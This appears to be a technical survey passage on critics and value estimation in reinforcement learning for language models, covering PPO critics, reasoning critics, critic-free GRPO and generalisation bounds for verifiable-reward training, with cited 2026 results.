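Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested only whether a critic correctly predicts whether the chance of success rises or falls between two points in a solution. A PPO critic was right 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent later. Their redesigned critic, which outputs a change for each token and adds up the changes, was right 52.7 percent of the time, or 53.9 percent when they excluded changes too small to distinguish from noise. Even so, two models trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics than the same models trained with ordinary PPO, so a critic can evidently be useful in training while being a very poor guide to any single step.

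One reason is that PPO can tolerate a bad critic. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that if training uses the final outcome of each attempt and subtracts the critic's estimate only as a baseline, errors in the estimate make the updates noisier but don't bias them. This is a reason not to infer bad behaviour from a large VEE in these models. The noise can still slow training, though. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine sampled completions and changed nothing else, the 7B model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time.

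Other common tests of a critic are easier to pass than VEE. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a critic that could already rank whole attempts at a problem when its outputs still couldn't be read as probabilities. The critics in that study scored a correct finished attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem 61 to 76 percent of the time. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measures calibration, or how closely the critic's predictions match the model's actual success rate. If the critic predicts 0.7, for example, the model should succeed about 70 percent of the time. The average gap was 0.043 when the critic first trained on a carefully chosen mixture of attempts, and 0.238 without that preparation. But a critic that always predicts the model's overall success rate would have a gap of zero and be useless as a warning.

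### A critic that reasons in text

An ordinary critic reads an unfinished solution and outputs a number in a single pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves too little computation for a hard prediction. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied sharply between random seeds.

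Their alternative is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the unfinished solution, then gives a score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. It first learns from example analyses written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its prediction and the actual result. Larger versions of this critic were clearly more accurate than small ones.

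The researchers then tested both kinds of critic on problems increasingly unlike those in training. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Math500, easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME24, harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA, general science | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

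The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. This is the most direct evidence here that a different kind of critic can have a smaller VEE in unreachable states. On AIME24, the typical error (the square root of the table's figure) fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

The errors shouldn't be compared between rows, however. The ordinary critic's lower error on AIME24 than on familiar problems may only reflect how hard AIME24 is. When a model fails at nearly every problem, most true values are close to 0, so a critic can be accurate by always predicting failure. Comparing both critics with one that always predicts the average success rate for the set would show how much they had learned about individual solutions. Squared errors also don't show whether the critics' predictions were too high or too low.

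GPT-5's general ability didn't make up for its lack of training on the particular model. Given only a prompt, it had a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 may be able to tell that a half-finished proof is sound, but the proof's value depends on whether a weaker model will finish it.

The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between steps, though far from reliable. Given eight candidates, it picked the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for random choice. Training with it took about 2.1 times as much computation per round as ordinary PPO and raised the final average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.4 to 51.9 percent. Shan and colleagues trained and tested it only in this setting, so it is unknown whether it would help with long tasks in which a model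 uses tools.

### Training without a critic

Many developers have stopped using critics. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its training data structures took up 112 GB of memory in Kazemnejad and colleagues' set-up, and the result was often inaccurate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is

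$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58, including the tokens in any sensible steps.

According to Shan and colleagues, PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour for this kind of training. Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's successors, such as DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, still apply a single value to the whole answer. Several of the 2026 papers above try to bring back the critic, so this could change, but for now a tester can't assume that a language model has one.

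A model without a critic has no VEE, so only Witty and colleagues' condition on return applies to it. The group average in GRPO resembles a value estimate but is measured after the model has answered. To get it for a new problem, a tester has to let the model try the problem, which is also how one measures the true value.

A tester could train a new critic for the finished model, as Shan and colleagues did for their fixed model, and it might be a useful monitor. But its errors would be little evidence of what the model itself had learned, because they would be the new critic's errors. To judge whether such a model generalises, testers have to give it unfamiliar problems and measure how often it succeeds.

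### Bounds on reward for new problems

A success rate measured on a sample of problems is only an estimate of the true rate. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives two bounds on how low the true rate could plausibly be, one for new problems of the same kind as in training and one for problems from a different source.

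The bound for familiar problems uses the training data. A model can do well on those problems by memorising them, so the bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. To keep the penalty small, the researchers compressed the result of training into very few adjustable numbers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, tested in four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percent below the compressed model's measured accuracy but still above the accuracy of the model before training. The bound doesn't apply to a different mix of problems.

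For a changed mix, the tester needs m new problems from the new source and n attempts at each. Let $\hat R$ be the average reward in this test and Δ the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Except with probability p, the expected reward is at least

$$\hat R - \Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2m}}$$

Suppose a model solves 60 percent of 1,000 new problems, with 16 attempts at each. With 95 percent confidence, its true success rate is at least 54.6 percent. With 100 problems, this lower bound falls to 43 percent. Extra attempts help much less than extra problems, because even with unlimited attempts the term in brackets can't fall below 1.

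The formula contains nothing about how far the new problems are from the old ones, or about how the model was trained. It is a confidence limit on a measured return, so it can't predict performance on a kind of problem that nobody has tried. It also relies on several assumptions:

- The test problems are independent draws from the mix that the model will face in use.
- A program can check answers to the new problems as well as it could check the old ones.
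- The reward has known limits.
- Nobody used the test problems to choose the model.

The last assumption is easy to violate. If a team tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 problems and keeps the best, the calculation must account for 20 chances of a lucky score. Replacing 2/p with 40/p does this and increases the margin in the example from 5.4 to 7.2 percentage points.

The assumption about the mix is harder to satisfy for models that act in the world. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools. They also report mixed evidence on whether this kind of training generalises. Some studies find that its gains are fragile on unseen problems, while others find that it generalises better than training on worked examples. The bound also concerns only an average, so rare failures can occur even when it holds.
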